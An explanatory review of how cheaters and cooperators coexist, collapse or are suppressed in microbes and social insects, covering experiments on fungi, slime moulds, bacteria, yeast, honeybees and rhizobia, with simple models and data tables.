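For the low-relatedness treatment, the researchers started eight lines from a strain that fuses freely and spread the spores so densely that they all joined into one colony. For the high-relatedness treatment, they started eight lines from a mutant that cannot fuse, so each spore grew into a separate colony. Twice a week they moved 1% of the spores to fresh medium. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, spore production had fallen to about a third of its original level in the lines that could fuse but had not changed significantly in the others.

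All eight low-relatedness lines contained a type that made far fewer spores alone than the original strain, alongside a social type that made about as many. Most of the low-yielding types outcompeted the original strain when they started at 10% of a mixture, which is what an obligate cheater should do. They had no significant advantage over a strain they could not fuse with. The researchers continued the lines for another ten transfers and counted the cheaters again:

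| Line | Cheaters after 31 transfers | Cheaters after 41 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 87% | 36% |
| 10 | 28% | 16% |
| 11 | 32% | 21% |
| 12 | 52% | 9% |
| 13 | 63% | 100% |
| 14 | 19% | 10% |
| 15 | 16% | 5% |
| 16 | 15% | 38% |

Seven of the eight lines still contained both types, with cheaters in the minority in each. In the eighth, line 13, only cheaters remained. The shares were still changing, by as much as 51 percentage points in line 9, so the final counts are not reliable estimates of stable ratios.

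To test for frequency dependence, the researchers grew the cheater and the social type from line 10 together at 10%, 50% and 90% cheaters, each at three densities, and did the same for line 13. The line 10 cheater had an advantage only when it was rare, and a significant disadvantage at 90%. The line 13 cheater had an advantage at every ratio. These results match what happened in the two lines and are good evidence that selection was maintaining the mixture in line 10. The other six mixtures may be stable for the same reason, but nobody tested them. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that social types may also have evolved resistance to cheating, which would keep cheaters rare without a fixed ratio.

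Three of the lines that could not fuse also contained low-yielding types. The share of these types rose in all three lines between the two counts, from 48% to 53% in the most affected line. The researchers did not test whether the low-yielding types were cheaters, but these types may have lived partly on substances that leaked from other colonies.

The mixtures might not last outside the laboratory. Wild *Neurospora* usually fuses only with close relatives, so cheaters would have fewer opportunities to cheat. The cheaters were also very poor at reproducing as females. This made no difference in the experiment, which used only asexual spores, but it could be a serious disadvantage in nature.

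### Winners that make weaker spores

Obligate cheaters seem to be absent or very rare in wild slime moulds, but wild clones differ greatly in how many spores they leave in mixtures. Wolf, Howie and colleagues (2015), in *Fitness Trade-offs Result in the Illusion of Social Success*, argue that most of these differences are not due to cheating. They mixed equal numbers of cells from pairs of strains, all from a small area of North Carolina, and counted each strain's spores. The strains formed a clear ranking by number of spores left.

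The researchers then measured the size and viability of the spores. Strains that made more spores made smaller ones (a genetic correlation of −0.72), and smaller spores were less likely to hatch and survive. For example, if one strain makes 60% of the spores in a mixture and half of them survive, while its partner makes 40% and three-quarters survive, both strains leave the same number of living offspring. When the researchers multiplied each strain's share of the spores by the viability of those spores, strains that made many spores did about as well as strains that made few.

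Wolf and colleagues suspect that the winners' cells divide more often inside the slug, which would produce more but smaller spores. If so, the extra spores do not come from avoiding the stalk, and the winners don't fit the definition of cheating, because they neither contribute less nor gain. But some differences in fitness remained after the correction for viability, and the researchers say these could reflect real cheating.

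Strains could be equally fit because they are at a stable ratio or because their shares change only by chance, so equal fitness is not enough to show stable coexistence. Wolf and colleagues favour chance, but their experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations because they mixed strains only in equal numbers.

Differences in the environment could also preserve several strains. *Understanding Microbial Divisions of Labor* notes that some cells never join the slug and instead wait for food to return. Waiting works better when food returns quickly, and forming spores works better when it does not, so strains that divide their cells differently between the two could coexist where periods of starvation vary in length. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) had eight wild clones compete for ten rounds of fruiting.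 One clone prevailed in every population at high relatedness, while three predominated in every population at low relatedness. The researchers concluded that cheating did not explain the difference, although the pattern resembles cheaters surviving where they have partners to exploit.

### Searching the genome for old variation

Laboratory experiments last for weeks or months, but DNA can preserve signs of selection over much longer periods. If cheating and resistance drove an arms race, each successful new variant of a gene would replace the old ones. These genes would then vary little within the species but differ greatly from those of related species. If several variants coexisted because each did better when rare, variation within the species would be high.

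In *Genomic Signatures of Cooperation and Conflict in the Social Amoeba* (2015), Ostrowski, Shen and colleagues tested these predictions with the genomes of 20 wild strains. They examined more than 150 places in the genome where mutations affect cheating. Variation around these genes was higher than elsewhere, but the genes had not diverged unusually far from those of a sister species. Strains from Texas and Virginia were also more alike at these genes than at others, as expected if selection kept the same variants in both populations. The researchers concluded that cheating had probably reached a long-lasting stalemate.

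One result from Ostrowski and colleagues is evidence against selection that maintains several variants. Such selection should keep many variants at intermediate frequencies, but they found more rare variants than expected.

de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, added 47 strains to the original 20 and found no sign of a stalemate. The 99 cheating genes they examined were no more variable than the rest of the genome. Genes that are active almost only during fruiting were more variable, but this variation included an unusual number of mutations that cut a protein short or delete part of a gene. The researchers attribute it to weak selection. Amoebae usually divide for many generations between rounds of fruiting, so harmful mutations in these genes can persist for a long time without any benefit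 from being rare.

Both teams found that cheating genes are active at much the same times as other genes, so weak selection of this kind does not explain the 2015 result. They disagree about whether cheating genes are unusually variable, perhaps partly because they measured different parts of the DNA. The clearest result in 2015 came from 20,000-letter stretches around each gene, while de Oliveira and colleagues measured variation in the parts that code for proteins. The later analysis used more than three times as many strains, and it leaves the genomic case for stable coexistence weak.

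High variation in social genes has other possible causes. *How social is social resistance?* explains that selection acts less efficiently on a gene whose effects depend partly on the success of relatives, so cooperative genes should be more variable even without cheaters. The lists of cheating genes come from laboratory mutants, so even if selection had preserved several natural variants of these genes, we would not know which cause cheating or what share of amoebae carry them.

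### One strategy that cooperates and cheats

Cheating could also persist without any lasting difference between cheaters and cooperators. *Strategic investment explains patterns of cooperation and cheating in a microbe* (Madgwick, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) presents a game in which a clone's best contribution to the stalk depends on its relatedness to the group, and tests the predictions by varying relatedness in slime moulds. A clone that makes up most of a fruiting body gains more from a good stalk, because most of the spores are its own.

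We can see the effect in a simplified version of such a game. Let two clones make up shares *p* and *q* of the cells, and let *x* and *y* be the shares of all cells that each puts into the stalk. Suppose that a spore's chance of dispersing is proportional to the total stalk, *x* + *y*. The first clone's success is then

(*p* − *x*)(*x* + *y*).

Its best contribution is *x* = (*p* − *y*)/2, and the second clone's is *y* = (*q* − *x*)/2. When both clones respond in this way, the contributions are:

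| Clone's share of the group | Share of its own cells that become stalk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 20% | 0% |

Real stalks contain fewer cells than this, because the benefit of a taller stalk does not keep rising in proportion to its height. But the pattern does not depend on any genetic difference in behaviour. In a group split 60 to 40, the clone with 40% of the cells gets half of the spores, so it looks like a cheater. If the same two clones met in the opposite proportions, the other clone would look like the cheater. Madgwick and colleagues conclude that every individual will appear to cooperate at some times and cheat at others.

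If this is right, cheating in slime moulds is largely a conditional tactic, and it makes little sense to ask what share of the amoebae are cheaters. But Wolf and colleagues found large inherited differences in how many spores clones left when two were mixed in equal numbers, whereas clones that all followed the same rule should leave equal numbers. The trade-off between the number and viability of spores could account for much of that gap. To find out whether any of the remaining differences are stable, researchers could test whether each of the same wild clones can increase when rare among the others, counting only the offspring that survive.

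## When cheaters take over and the population collapses

Cheaters can increase their share of a population even while both cheaters and cooperators are dying out. Suppose a culture contains 100 cooperators and 900 cheaters, and the public good is now so scarce that both types decline. If the cooperators decline by 50% and the cheaters by 40%, 50 cooperators and 540 cheaters remain. The cheaters' share has risen from 90% to 91.5%, although there are 360 fewer of them. A cheater that mutated back into a cooperator would not reverse the decline, because its neighbours would use most of the public good it made and outcompete it.

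This is an example of the tragedy of the commons, named after Garrett Hardin's account of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each one gains by adding more animals. The population is likely to die out if it cannot live without the public good, cooperators keep none of the good for themselves, and they gain no other advantage from being rare. Cooperators that do better when rare, such as the yeast that keep 1% of their sugar, may recover before they disappear.

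### A model in which any cheaters are fatal

A chemostat is a culture vessel with a constant inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow of used medium and cells. Cells that divide too slowly to replace those lost in the outflow eventually disappear. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, modelled cooperators and cheaters in such a vessel. The medium supplies a raw nutrient, *S*, that cells cannot absorb until an enzyme, *E*, converts it into a digested nutrient, *P*. With *X*₁ as the amount of cooperators and *X*₂ as the amount of cheaters, the model is

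d*S*/d*t* = *D*(*S*⁰ − *S*) − *G*(*E*, *S*)

d*P*/d*t* = *G*(*E*, *S*) − (*X*₁ + *X*₂)*F*(*P*)/*γ* − *DP*

d*E*/d*t* = (1 − *q*)*X*₁*F*(*P*) − *DE*

d*X*₁/d*t* = *X*₁(*qF*(*P*) − *D*)

d*X*₂/d*t* = *X*₂(*F*(*P*) − *D*).

Here *D* is the dilution rate, the fraction of the culture that the inflow replaces per unit of time, and *S*⁰ is the concentration of raw nutrient in the inflow. *G* is the rate of digestion, *F*(*P*) is how fast a cell grows if it puts all its food into growth, and *γ* is the conversion factor from food to cells. Cheaters put all their food into growth, while cooperators put in only a fraction *q* and use the rest to make the enzyme.

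In the last two equations, both types lose cells to the outflow at the same rate, but cooperators grow more slowly, so the ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls at the proportional rate (1 − *q*)*F*(*P*). The ratio therefore falls whenever there is any digested food, whatever the mix of cooperators and cheaters.

The two types therefore cannot settle at a stable ratio. Cooperators hold steady when *qF*(*P*) = *D* and cheaters when *F*(*P*) = *D*, which cannot both be true if *q* is less than 1. The population cannot cycle either, because a cycle would have to return the ratio to an earlier value. Cooperators cannot keep cheaters out, because any food level that holds cooperators steady lets cheaters increase. Cheaters cannot survive alone, because they do not replace the enzyme that washes away. Schuster and colleagues proved that cooperators, cheaters, enzyme and digested nutrient all fall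 to zero if any cheaters are present at the start. The result still holds if the dilution rate and nutrient supply fluctuate, or if digestion takes several chemical steps.

In one simulation, cooperators put 80% of their food into growth (*q* = 0.8) and the dilution rate was 1. Cooperators alone settle where *F*(*P*) = 1.25. A few cheaters added to them would grow at a net rate of 0.25, doubling in the time it takes to replace the culture's volume about 2.8 times. When the researchers started with a mixture, the cooperators soon peaked and declined. The cheaters kept increasing for a while, then crashed too.

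The population can collapse before cheaters reach 100%. The ratio of cooperators to cheaters falls more slowly as the food runs out, because cells that barely grow lose little by making the enzyme. A few cooperators can therefore remain until the last cells wash out.

Cooperators without cheaters can persist indefinitely in the model, but only if they start with enough cells, enzyme or digested food. Otherwise they wash out before they can build up a supply. If the dilution rate is high enough, they wash out however much they start with.

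The theorem treats the amount of each type as a continuous quantity, so even a thousandth of a cheater could multiply. A real culture could lose a single new cheater by chance. With the numbers above, a cheater divides at a rate of 1.25 and washes out at a rate of 1, so the chance that its lineage disappears early on is 1/1.25, or 80%. If mutation kept producing cheaters, these losses would only delay the collapse.

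### Testing the model with bacteria

Biologists have often predicted collapse from the faster growth of cheaters without seeing the population die. In an ordinary flask, there may be no collapse to see, because cells that run out of digestible food stop dividing but remain there. A chemostat continuously removes cells, so the population shrinks if they stop dividing.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, a protein that the bacteria must digest outside the cell with enzymes called proteases. Cells of the normal strain release a signal molecule and start making proteases when they are crowded enough for the signal to build up, a process called quorum sensing. The cheater was a mutant without *lasR*, a gene that cells need to respond to the signal.

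The researchers first checked that the mutant was a cheater. It hardly grew on gelatin alone, but when it began as 1% of a mixture with the normal strain, it rose to 4.3% in 36 hours. They then ran two chemostats with only the normal strain and four that began with 10% cheaters. After an initial period without flow, they ran the pumps for about eight days, replacing 12% of the volume every hour. At that rate, a culture that stopped growing would lose about 94% of its cells in a day.

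| Culture | Density after about eight days of flow | Cells that made no protease |
|---|---|---|
| Normal strain only (2 runs) | Steady at about 0.30 | 3% and 5% |
| Mixed (3 of 4 runs) | Too low to detect | Levelled off near 80% |
| Mixed (1 of 4 runs) | About 0.05 | Declined to a low share |

The densities measure how cloudy the cultures were, and all the cultures started at about 0.05. Three of the four mixed populations collapsed, as the theorem predicts, and the fourth became very sparse. By the end, mutants that made no protease had appeared in both of the runs without added cheaters. If those mutants were cheaters, the theorem implies that these cultures would eventually have collapsed too.

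Lynn and colleagues added quorum sensing to the model to explain why the cheaters levelled off. As cooperators become sparse, the signal weakens and the cooperators stop making protease. They then grow about as fast as the cheaters, so the ratio stops changing while both types wash out. The steady 80% does not count as stable coexistence because the whole population was collapsing.

The cheaters' share was higher than the model had predicted, and the researchers suspected that faster-growing cheaters had evolved. They took three cheaters from the end of each of the three collapsed cultures and grew them with the normal strain. Eight of the nine had a greater advantage than the original cheater. In one culture, the new cheaters had apparently descended from cooperators and replaced the original cheaters. The researchers suggest that a faster-growing cooperator evolved in the culture that did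 not fully collapse, but did not test this.

The bacteria's other genes also affect how stable cooperation is. *Inactivation of MexT in Pseudomonas aeruginosa PAO1 destabilizes cooperation* describes cultures of the same laboratory strain grown for up to 30 days on casein, a milk protein. Restoring one regulatory gene or deleting another made cooperation less stable.

### Different cheaters, different fates

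Starvation kills many cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* that do not become spores, a natural version of the chemostat's constant losses. When Fiegna and Velicer mixed cheating and normal strains, the result depended on the cheater. Some cheaters persisted at high frequencies with little effect on the total population, and others persisted after causing a severe crash. Some died out while the normal strain survived, and in some mixtures both strains died out.

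A cheater can eliminate itself in this way if it needs help from normal cells to form spores. As the cheater becomes common, fewer cells of either type survive starvation. If only a few spores are left, they may by chance all belong to the normal strain, which can then grow back without the cheater.

These experiments may exaggerate how often cheaters cause crashes in soil, because laboratory populations usually grow in rich medium before starving. *M. xanthus* eats other microbes, and *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that feeding on nutrient-poor prey before starvation may reduce or prevent cheating in some cases.

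### Density and cheating in yeast

Sugar-sharing yeast can maintain a stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters, but the population can still collapse. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore grew 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares of cooperators. They diluted every culture 667-fold each day, so the yeast had to double more than nine times a day to maintain their density. In the earlier coexistence experiments, researchers started each day's growth at a fixed density, so the population could not shrink from one day to the next.

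Cultures that began with enough cells and cooperators moved towards a mixture with 8.6% cooperators. They reached it by a spiral path, in which density and the cooperators' share rose and fell out of step. Allen and Nowak (2013), in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, describe the feedback that produces the spiral:

| Cheaters' share | Population density | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
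| Low | High | Sugar is plentiful and cheaters outgrow cooperators |
| High | High | Cooperators make too little sugar, so density falls |
| High | Low | Cooperators outgrow cheaters because they keep some of their own sugar |
| Low | Low | Cooperators release more sugar and density rises |

Cultures that began with too few cells or too few cooperators went extinct because the yeast could not grow fast enough to replace the cells lost at each dilution. The cooperators' share of the population rose as these cultures died out, whereas in the chemostat model it falls as the population dies. This share is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a population is recovering.

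The stable mixture was nearly as dense as a culture of pure cooperators, with about 57,800 cells per microlitre compared with 59,600. But it had only about one-twelfth as many cooperators, so it was much closer to the point at which the yeast could not make enough sugar to recover. Sanchez and Gore tested both kinds of culture by diluting them more heavily:

| Test | Pure cooperators that survived | Mixtures that survived |
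|---|---|---|
| One day of 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sudden, lasting change from 667-fold to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| The same change in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the first test, a mixed culture restarted with about 360 cells, only about 31 of them cooperators, while a pure culture restarted with about 370 cooperators. In tests at other shock strengths, mixed cultures could withstand shocks only about a fifth as strong as pure cultures of cooperators could.

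The mixtures survived the slower change because they had time to adjust. They could adjust probably because heavier dilution makes the culture spend more of each day at low density, where cooperators grow faster than cheaters. The cooperators' share can then rise before conditions get worse again, but a sudden change leaves too little time for this.

### Cooperators can gain overall while losing in every mixed group

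Cooperators can also recover if the population consists of many groups, because groups with more cooperators grow larger. In 2009, John Chuang, Olivier Rivoire and Stanislas Leibler demonstrated this effect, an example of Simpson's paradox, with two engineered strains of *Escherichia coli*.

For example, suppose an experimenter starts 100 groups, each with two cells picked at random from a pool that is half cooperators and half cheaters. On average, 25 groups begin with two cooperators, 50 with one of each and 25 with two cheaters. Suppose also that pure cooperator groups grow to 100 cells, mixed groups to 90 and pure cheater groups to 10. In the mixed groups, cheaters increase from 50% to 60%.

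| Founders | Number of groups | Cooperators after growth | Cheaters after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 25 | 2,500 | 0 |
| One of each | 50 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Two cheaters | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 100 | 4,300 | 2,950 |

Cooperators have increased from 50% to 59% of the total, even though their share fell in every mixed group. If the experimenter pools all the cells and founds new groups from them each round, cooperators keep increasing to about 89%.

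They stop there because each type leaves more descendants than the other when it is rare. A rare cheater almost always shares a group with a cooperator and leaves 54 descendants, while most cooperators are grouped with each other and leave 50 each. A rare cooperator leaves 36 descendants, while each cheater in a group of only cheaters leaves 5. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators in the whole population is therefore stable, although cheaters gain in every group that contains both types.

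The effect depends on having few founders. If 20 cells founded each group, most groups would begin with close to 10 of each type and grow to similar sizes. Cheaters would then usually gain overall because they gain within each group.

*Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits* reports that exploiters and cooperators in *Myxococcus* could coexist when a larger part of the population passed to the next round. When only a small part did, selection favoured uniform populations of strong cooperators.

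### How a collapse can bring cooperators back

Chuang and his colleagues had to dilute their cultures to get groups with few founders. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations* that a collapse caused by cheaters can also produce such groups. When few cells survive, some of the next groups will contain only cooperators by chance. If 20% of the survivors are cooperators, a group with one founder has a 20% chance of being purely cooperative. The chance is 4% with two founders and about one in ten million with ten.

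In one computer model, cheaters spread and the population shrank until some groups contained only cooperators. Those groups grew larger than the others and restored the population, and then cheaters invaded again. The cycle could repeat indefinitely.

To test the idea, Moreno-Fenoll and colleagues engineered *E. coli* cooperators that released a signal molecule. In both cooperators and cheaters, the signal activated a gene that helped the cells survive the antibiotic gentamicin. The researchers divided a population with 20% cooperators among many small wells, let the signal build up and then added the antibiotic. In the first round, each well began with so many cells that all the wells had nearly the same mixture. The population fell sharply, especially at the higher of two doses.

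The researchers then started a second round at the densities left by the first. The population that had fallen further now had so few cells per well that some wells contained only cooperators. These wells were the most likely to recover, so cooperators typically increased overall and the population grew back. The larger collapse was better for cooperation because it separated the two types more completely.

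The evidence for a repeating cycle is weaker, because the experiment lasted only two rounds. The researchers followed some sets of wells through the whole second round, but they estimated most of the recovery by testing pure cooperator and pure cheater groups separately. Some cheaters also survived without the signal because mutations made them resistant to gentamicin. These mutants were more common in larger populations and at lower doses.

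A population can also shrink too far to recover. In the model from *Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons*, producer-only groups became more common after each decline. If those few groups failed to reproduce, the whole population died out.

### Recovery by new mutations

Cooperators can recover without separate groups if they acquire a useful mutation first. In *Adaptation to a new environment allows cooperators to purge cheaters stochastically*, Waite and Shou engineered yeast cooperators that supplied essential nutrients and cheaters that exploited those nutrients. The cooperators were less fit than the cheaters at first, but they quickly dominated some of the mixed cultures. Both types had adapted, but cooperators taken from those cultures had adapted better. They outperformed the cheaters they had grown with, even though these cheaters were fitter than the original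 cooperators. Cooperators prevailed in only a fraction of the cultures, so such mutations are not a dependable defence.

A cheater can evolve into a cooperator. In 2006, Fiegna, Velicer and their colleagues reported this in an obligate *M. xanthus* cheater. According to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, most mixtures of this cheater and a cooperative strain died out. In one, a descendant of the cheater, which the researchers named Phoenix, began to cooperate and produced more surviving cells than either original strain.

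*Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* explains the genetic change. The cheater differed from its cooperative ancestor by 14 mutations. It made few spores on its own because a small RNA called Pxr, which blocks spore formation while food is available, kept blocking it during starvation. A single-letter DNA mutation disabled Pxr, and the cells could form spores again. The ancestor had a working copy of Pxr, so the mutation did not restore the ancestor's genes. This is good evidence that losing cooperation can be reversible, but it is a single case. A cheater that has lost an entire enzyme gene would be much less likely to recover it.

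### Local collapse and persistence across many groups

Cheating can persist in a species even if every group that cheaters enter dies out, as long as groups of cooperators start new groups faster than cheaters destroy the old ones. Suppose cheaters always appear eight weeks after a group forms and destroy it two weeks later. If each group starts a new group of cooperators every eight weeks on average, it leaves an average of 1.25 successors and the species can persist. If it starts one every 12 weeks, it leaves about 0.83 and the species eventually disappears.

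In the first case, cheaters are present for only the last two of a group's ten weeks, so most groups contain none at any given time. Cheaters could therefore remain a minority across the species even though they take over wherever they appear. A biologist who followed a single group would see it collapse, but a survey of many groups at once would find a small and fairly steady share of cheaters.

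Cheaters can persist in this way only if mutation keeps producing them or if some of them reach other cooperative groups before their own group dies. But if cheaters spread too easily, they can reach new groups of cooperators before those groups have founded any others. If individuals move between groups constantly, the groups become one well-mixed population, and a collapse that would have been confined to one group affects the whole population.

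## Policing, sanctions and metabolic constraints that keep cheaters rare

Cheaters destroyed most of the mixed chemostat cultures because they used the same food as cooperators without making protease. In many other species, cheating brings a penalty. Policing is behaviour that makes cheating less rewarding for others, such as poisoning cheaters or eating their eggs. A sanction is a cut in the benefits that a partner supplies to a cheater. Cheating can also harm the cheater without any response from others, for example when the mutation that stops a cell from cooperating also disables something the cell needs.

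### How a penalty changes the outcome

A penalty can exclude cheaters, hold them at a stable share or only slow their spread, depending on how it changes as they become more common. Let *p* be the cheaters' share of the population and *c* the growth a cheater gains by not cooperating.

| Penalty | Cheater's net advantage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating has a built-in cost *h* | *c* − *h* | Cheaters disappear if *h* > *c* and take over if *h* < *c* |
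| A partner withholds benefits worth *w* | *c* − *w* | Cheaters disappear if *w* > *c* and take over if *w* < *c* |
| Every cooperator always releases the same amount of toxin | *c* − *k*(1 − *p*) | The starting ratio decides if *k* > *c* |
| Each cooperator releases more toxin as cheaters spread | *c* − *kp*(1 − *p*) | A stable minority of cheaters is possible if *k* > 4*c* |

Here *k* measures how much the toxin harms cheaters. If cooperators always release it, rare cheaters suffer most because nearly all their neighbours are producing it. With *c* = 0.02 and *k* = 0.1, cheaters disappear if they start below 80% of the population and take over if they start above that.

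If cooperators release toxin only in response to cheaters, rare cheaters meet very little of it and increase. With *c* = 0.016 and *k* = 0.1, they settle at 20%. If cheaters exceed 80%, there are too few cooperators to stop them.

### Do bacteria police cheaters with cyanide?

The cheaters in the chemostat were *lasR* mutants of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which cannot respond to the quorum-sensing signal. In test tubes containing the milk protein casein and ammonium sulfate, these mutants usually level off at about 20–40% of the population. In *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) proposed that cooperators restrain them with hydrogen cyanide. The LasR system switches on a second signalling system, which switches on cyanide production. Wang and colleagues reported that making cyanide slows cooperators down but harms *lasR*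 mutants more.

In *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) followed mixtures that began with 1% cheaters. With ammonium sulfate, cheaters levelled off near 20%. Without it, they increased quickly, and four of the five populations collapsed. The bacteria make cyanide from the amino acid glycine, and ammonium slows a competing reaction that uses up glycine, leaving more for cyanide. But ammonium also supplies nitrogen. Without it, cells need protease to obtain nitrogen as well as carbon, and that alone may increase the advantage of cheating.

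*Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) tested the role of cyanide more directly by growing *lasR* mutants with either normal cooperators or cooperators that lacked a gene for making cyanide. The mutants began at 1% and gained equally against both over 24 hours. Well-aerated cultures, like those in the 2015 experiments, contained no detectable cyanide. Adding 100 micromolar cyanide slowed *lasR* mutants and normal cells equally. The cyanide itself switched on resistance genes in the mutants, so they did not need the quorum-sensing signal to protect themselves.

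Later that year, Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase*. Cyanide halved survival at about 470 micromolar in normal cells and at only 60 in *lasR* mutants. The oxidase in the title is an enzyme that lets cells keep using oxygen despite cyanide. When the researchers deleted its gene from cooperators, cheaters rose from 1% to about 50% within three days, and the researchers could not keep the mixed culture going after the fifth day.

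That deletion experiment does not settle the disagreement, because cheaters would also spread if they resist cyanide as well as normal cells do. Cooperators without the enzyme would then be the only vulnerable cells. Yan and colleagues found that adding catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, let cheaters spread, which suggests that oxidative damage had been holding them back. Cyanide can cause such damage, but so can pyocyanin, another toxin that quorum sensing controls. Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues (2018) identified pyocyanin as a restraint on cheating in the same species.

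The levelling-off near 20% is therefore better established than its cause. In Yan and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the signalling system that controls cyanide became almost twice as active in cooperators when 10% of the cells were cheaters, which fits the last row of the table. Smith and colleagues instead suggest that useful mutations arise mostly in cooperators because cooperators are more numerous. The cheaters' share could then stop rising without any policing.

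### Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs

Honeybee workers can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker that lays them gains sons that the rest of the colony raises. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) showed that other workers remove these eggs much faster than they remove the queen's.

Workers kill about 98% of worker-laid eggs, according to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*. Kirk Visscher estimated in 1996 that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs. If 2% of those eggs survive, along with 90% of the queen's, workers' sons make up about 0.17% of the surviving males. Their share of adult males is close to this, at about one in 1,000. Laying workers are also rare, since roughly one worker in 1,000 or fewer has active ovaries when the colony has a queen.

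Relatedness can explain why workers would rather raise the queen's sons than one another's. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a son of the queen. If the queen has mated with *n* males, who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is

1/8 + 1/(4*n*).

A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the queen mated once and 0.15 if she mated with ten males, as honeybee queens commonly do. If the queen mated with more than two males, a worker gains by replacing another worker's son with the queen's. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes a second explanation for policing, which is that egg-laying workers make the colony less productive. Policing could then be advantageous even in species whose queens mate once.

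Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that a smaller share of workers had active ovaries where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). The share rose with relatedness (0.82), although it should fall if workers stay sterile voluntarily to help relatives. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) used a model to explain why few workers even try to reproduce under effective policing. A worker that lays eggs has less time for useful work, and if 98% of her eggs die, she gets little in return. The comparison covers only ten species, but both correlations are strong and suggest that enforcement, rather than voluntary restraint, limits worker reproduction.

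Policing in honeybees keeps cheating rare but does not eliminate it. Almost any worker could cheat by laying eggs, so cheating can persist without a separate genetic type of cheater. Some lineages do inherit a way to evade policing. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing* describes rare "anarchistic" honeybees that lay eggs even when the queen is present and coat them with chemicals resembling hers, which probably protects the eggs from other workers.

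### Soybeans that cut off oxygen

Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They convert nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugar and oxygen. Converting nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to reproduce. A plant usually hosts several strains, so a strain that converts no nitrogen could live on a plant that the other strains keep healthy and gradually replace them.

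In 2003, Toby Kiers and her colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize rhizobia that supply no nitrogen. They used one normal strain throughout, since different strains might differ in other ways, and replaced the nitrogen around some roots with argon so that the rhizobia there had nothing to convert. They repeated the test on whole plants, halves of root systems and single nodules. Rhizobia that could not supply nitrogen left about half as many descendants as those that could. The oxygen supply to their nodules also fell, which may be how the plant limits their growth.

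A 50% loss is enough to exclude any strain that gains less than a doubling of its growth by not converting nitrogen, provided that it has the nodule to itself. If two strains share a nodule, the plant may be unable to penalize one without the other. Suppose that a non-converting strain grows 20% more than its rival and that the plant halves growth only in nodules that supply no nitrogen. The non-converting strain's success relative to its rival's is 0.6 in a nodule of its own and 1.2 in a shared one. If two randomly chosen cells found every nodule, its average success is

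1.2(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*,

which equals the rival's success of 1 when *p* = 1/3. The strain would settle at a third of the population, because when it is rarer it shares more of its nodules with the rival. It could not invade at all unless at least two-thirds of nodules had two founders.

Biologists disagree about how many wild rhizobia are cheaters. Many strains supply little nitrogen, but those that also reproduce poorly are bad partners rather than cheaters. Maren Friesen's 2012 review found that strains that helped plants more usually did better themselves. None of the 80 mutations in her survey helped the rhizobia at the plant's expense. Kiers, William Ratcliff and Ford Denison replied that many of these experiments gave each plant only one strain. A helpful strain then produces a larger plant with more room for its own nodules, so helping appears to benefit the strain. When strains share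 a plant, a cheater would also benefit from the larger plant.

Later field evidence supports cheating in at least one case. In 2019, Kelsey Gano-Cohen and her colleagues studied rhizobia on a wild Californian legume and found that some strains gave their hosts almost no benefit yet reproduced unusually well inside them. The less helpful strains also tended to be more common locally. This suggests that some strains can escape sanctions, though it does not show how common cheaters are in other legumes.

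### Cheating that carries its own cost

In *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate*, Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg (2012) found a penalty on cheaters that doesn't require cooperators to react. In *P. aeruginosa*, LasR controls both the proteases that cells share and an enzyme that breaks down the nutrient adenosine inside the cell. A *lasR* mutant can use protein its neighbours have digested but makes poor use of adenosine. When the medium contained both protein and adenosine, the mutants no longer spread as they did on protein alone.

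*Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* confirmed that *lasR* mutants starting at 1% or 10% failed to invade in a medium with equal amounts of casein and adenosine. The mutants cannot digest adenosine, but the paper also notes another possible reason for their failure. Cooperators that feed on adenosine instead of casein may need less protease, which would leave less cooperation to exploit. Either way, this restraint depends on adenosine being available.

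Cooperators can also remove the advantage of cheating by cooperating only when it barely slows their own growth. João Xavier, Wook Kim and Kevin Foster showed this in 2011 with rhamnolipids, soapy molecules that help *P. aeruginosa* colonies spread across a surface. Rhamnolipids contain a lot of carbon but no nitrogen. Normal cells make them only when a shortage of nitrogen limits growth and they have carbon to spare. A mutant that made none therefore saved almost nothing and gained no advantage over normal cells. When the researchers engineered a strain to make rhamnolipids all the time, the same kind of mutant quickly replaced it.

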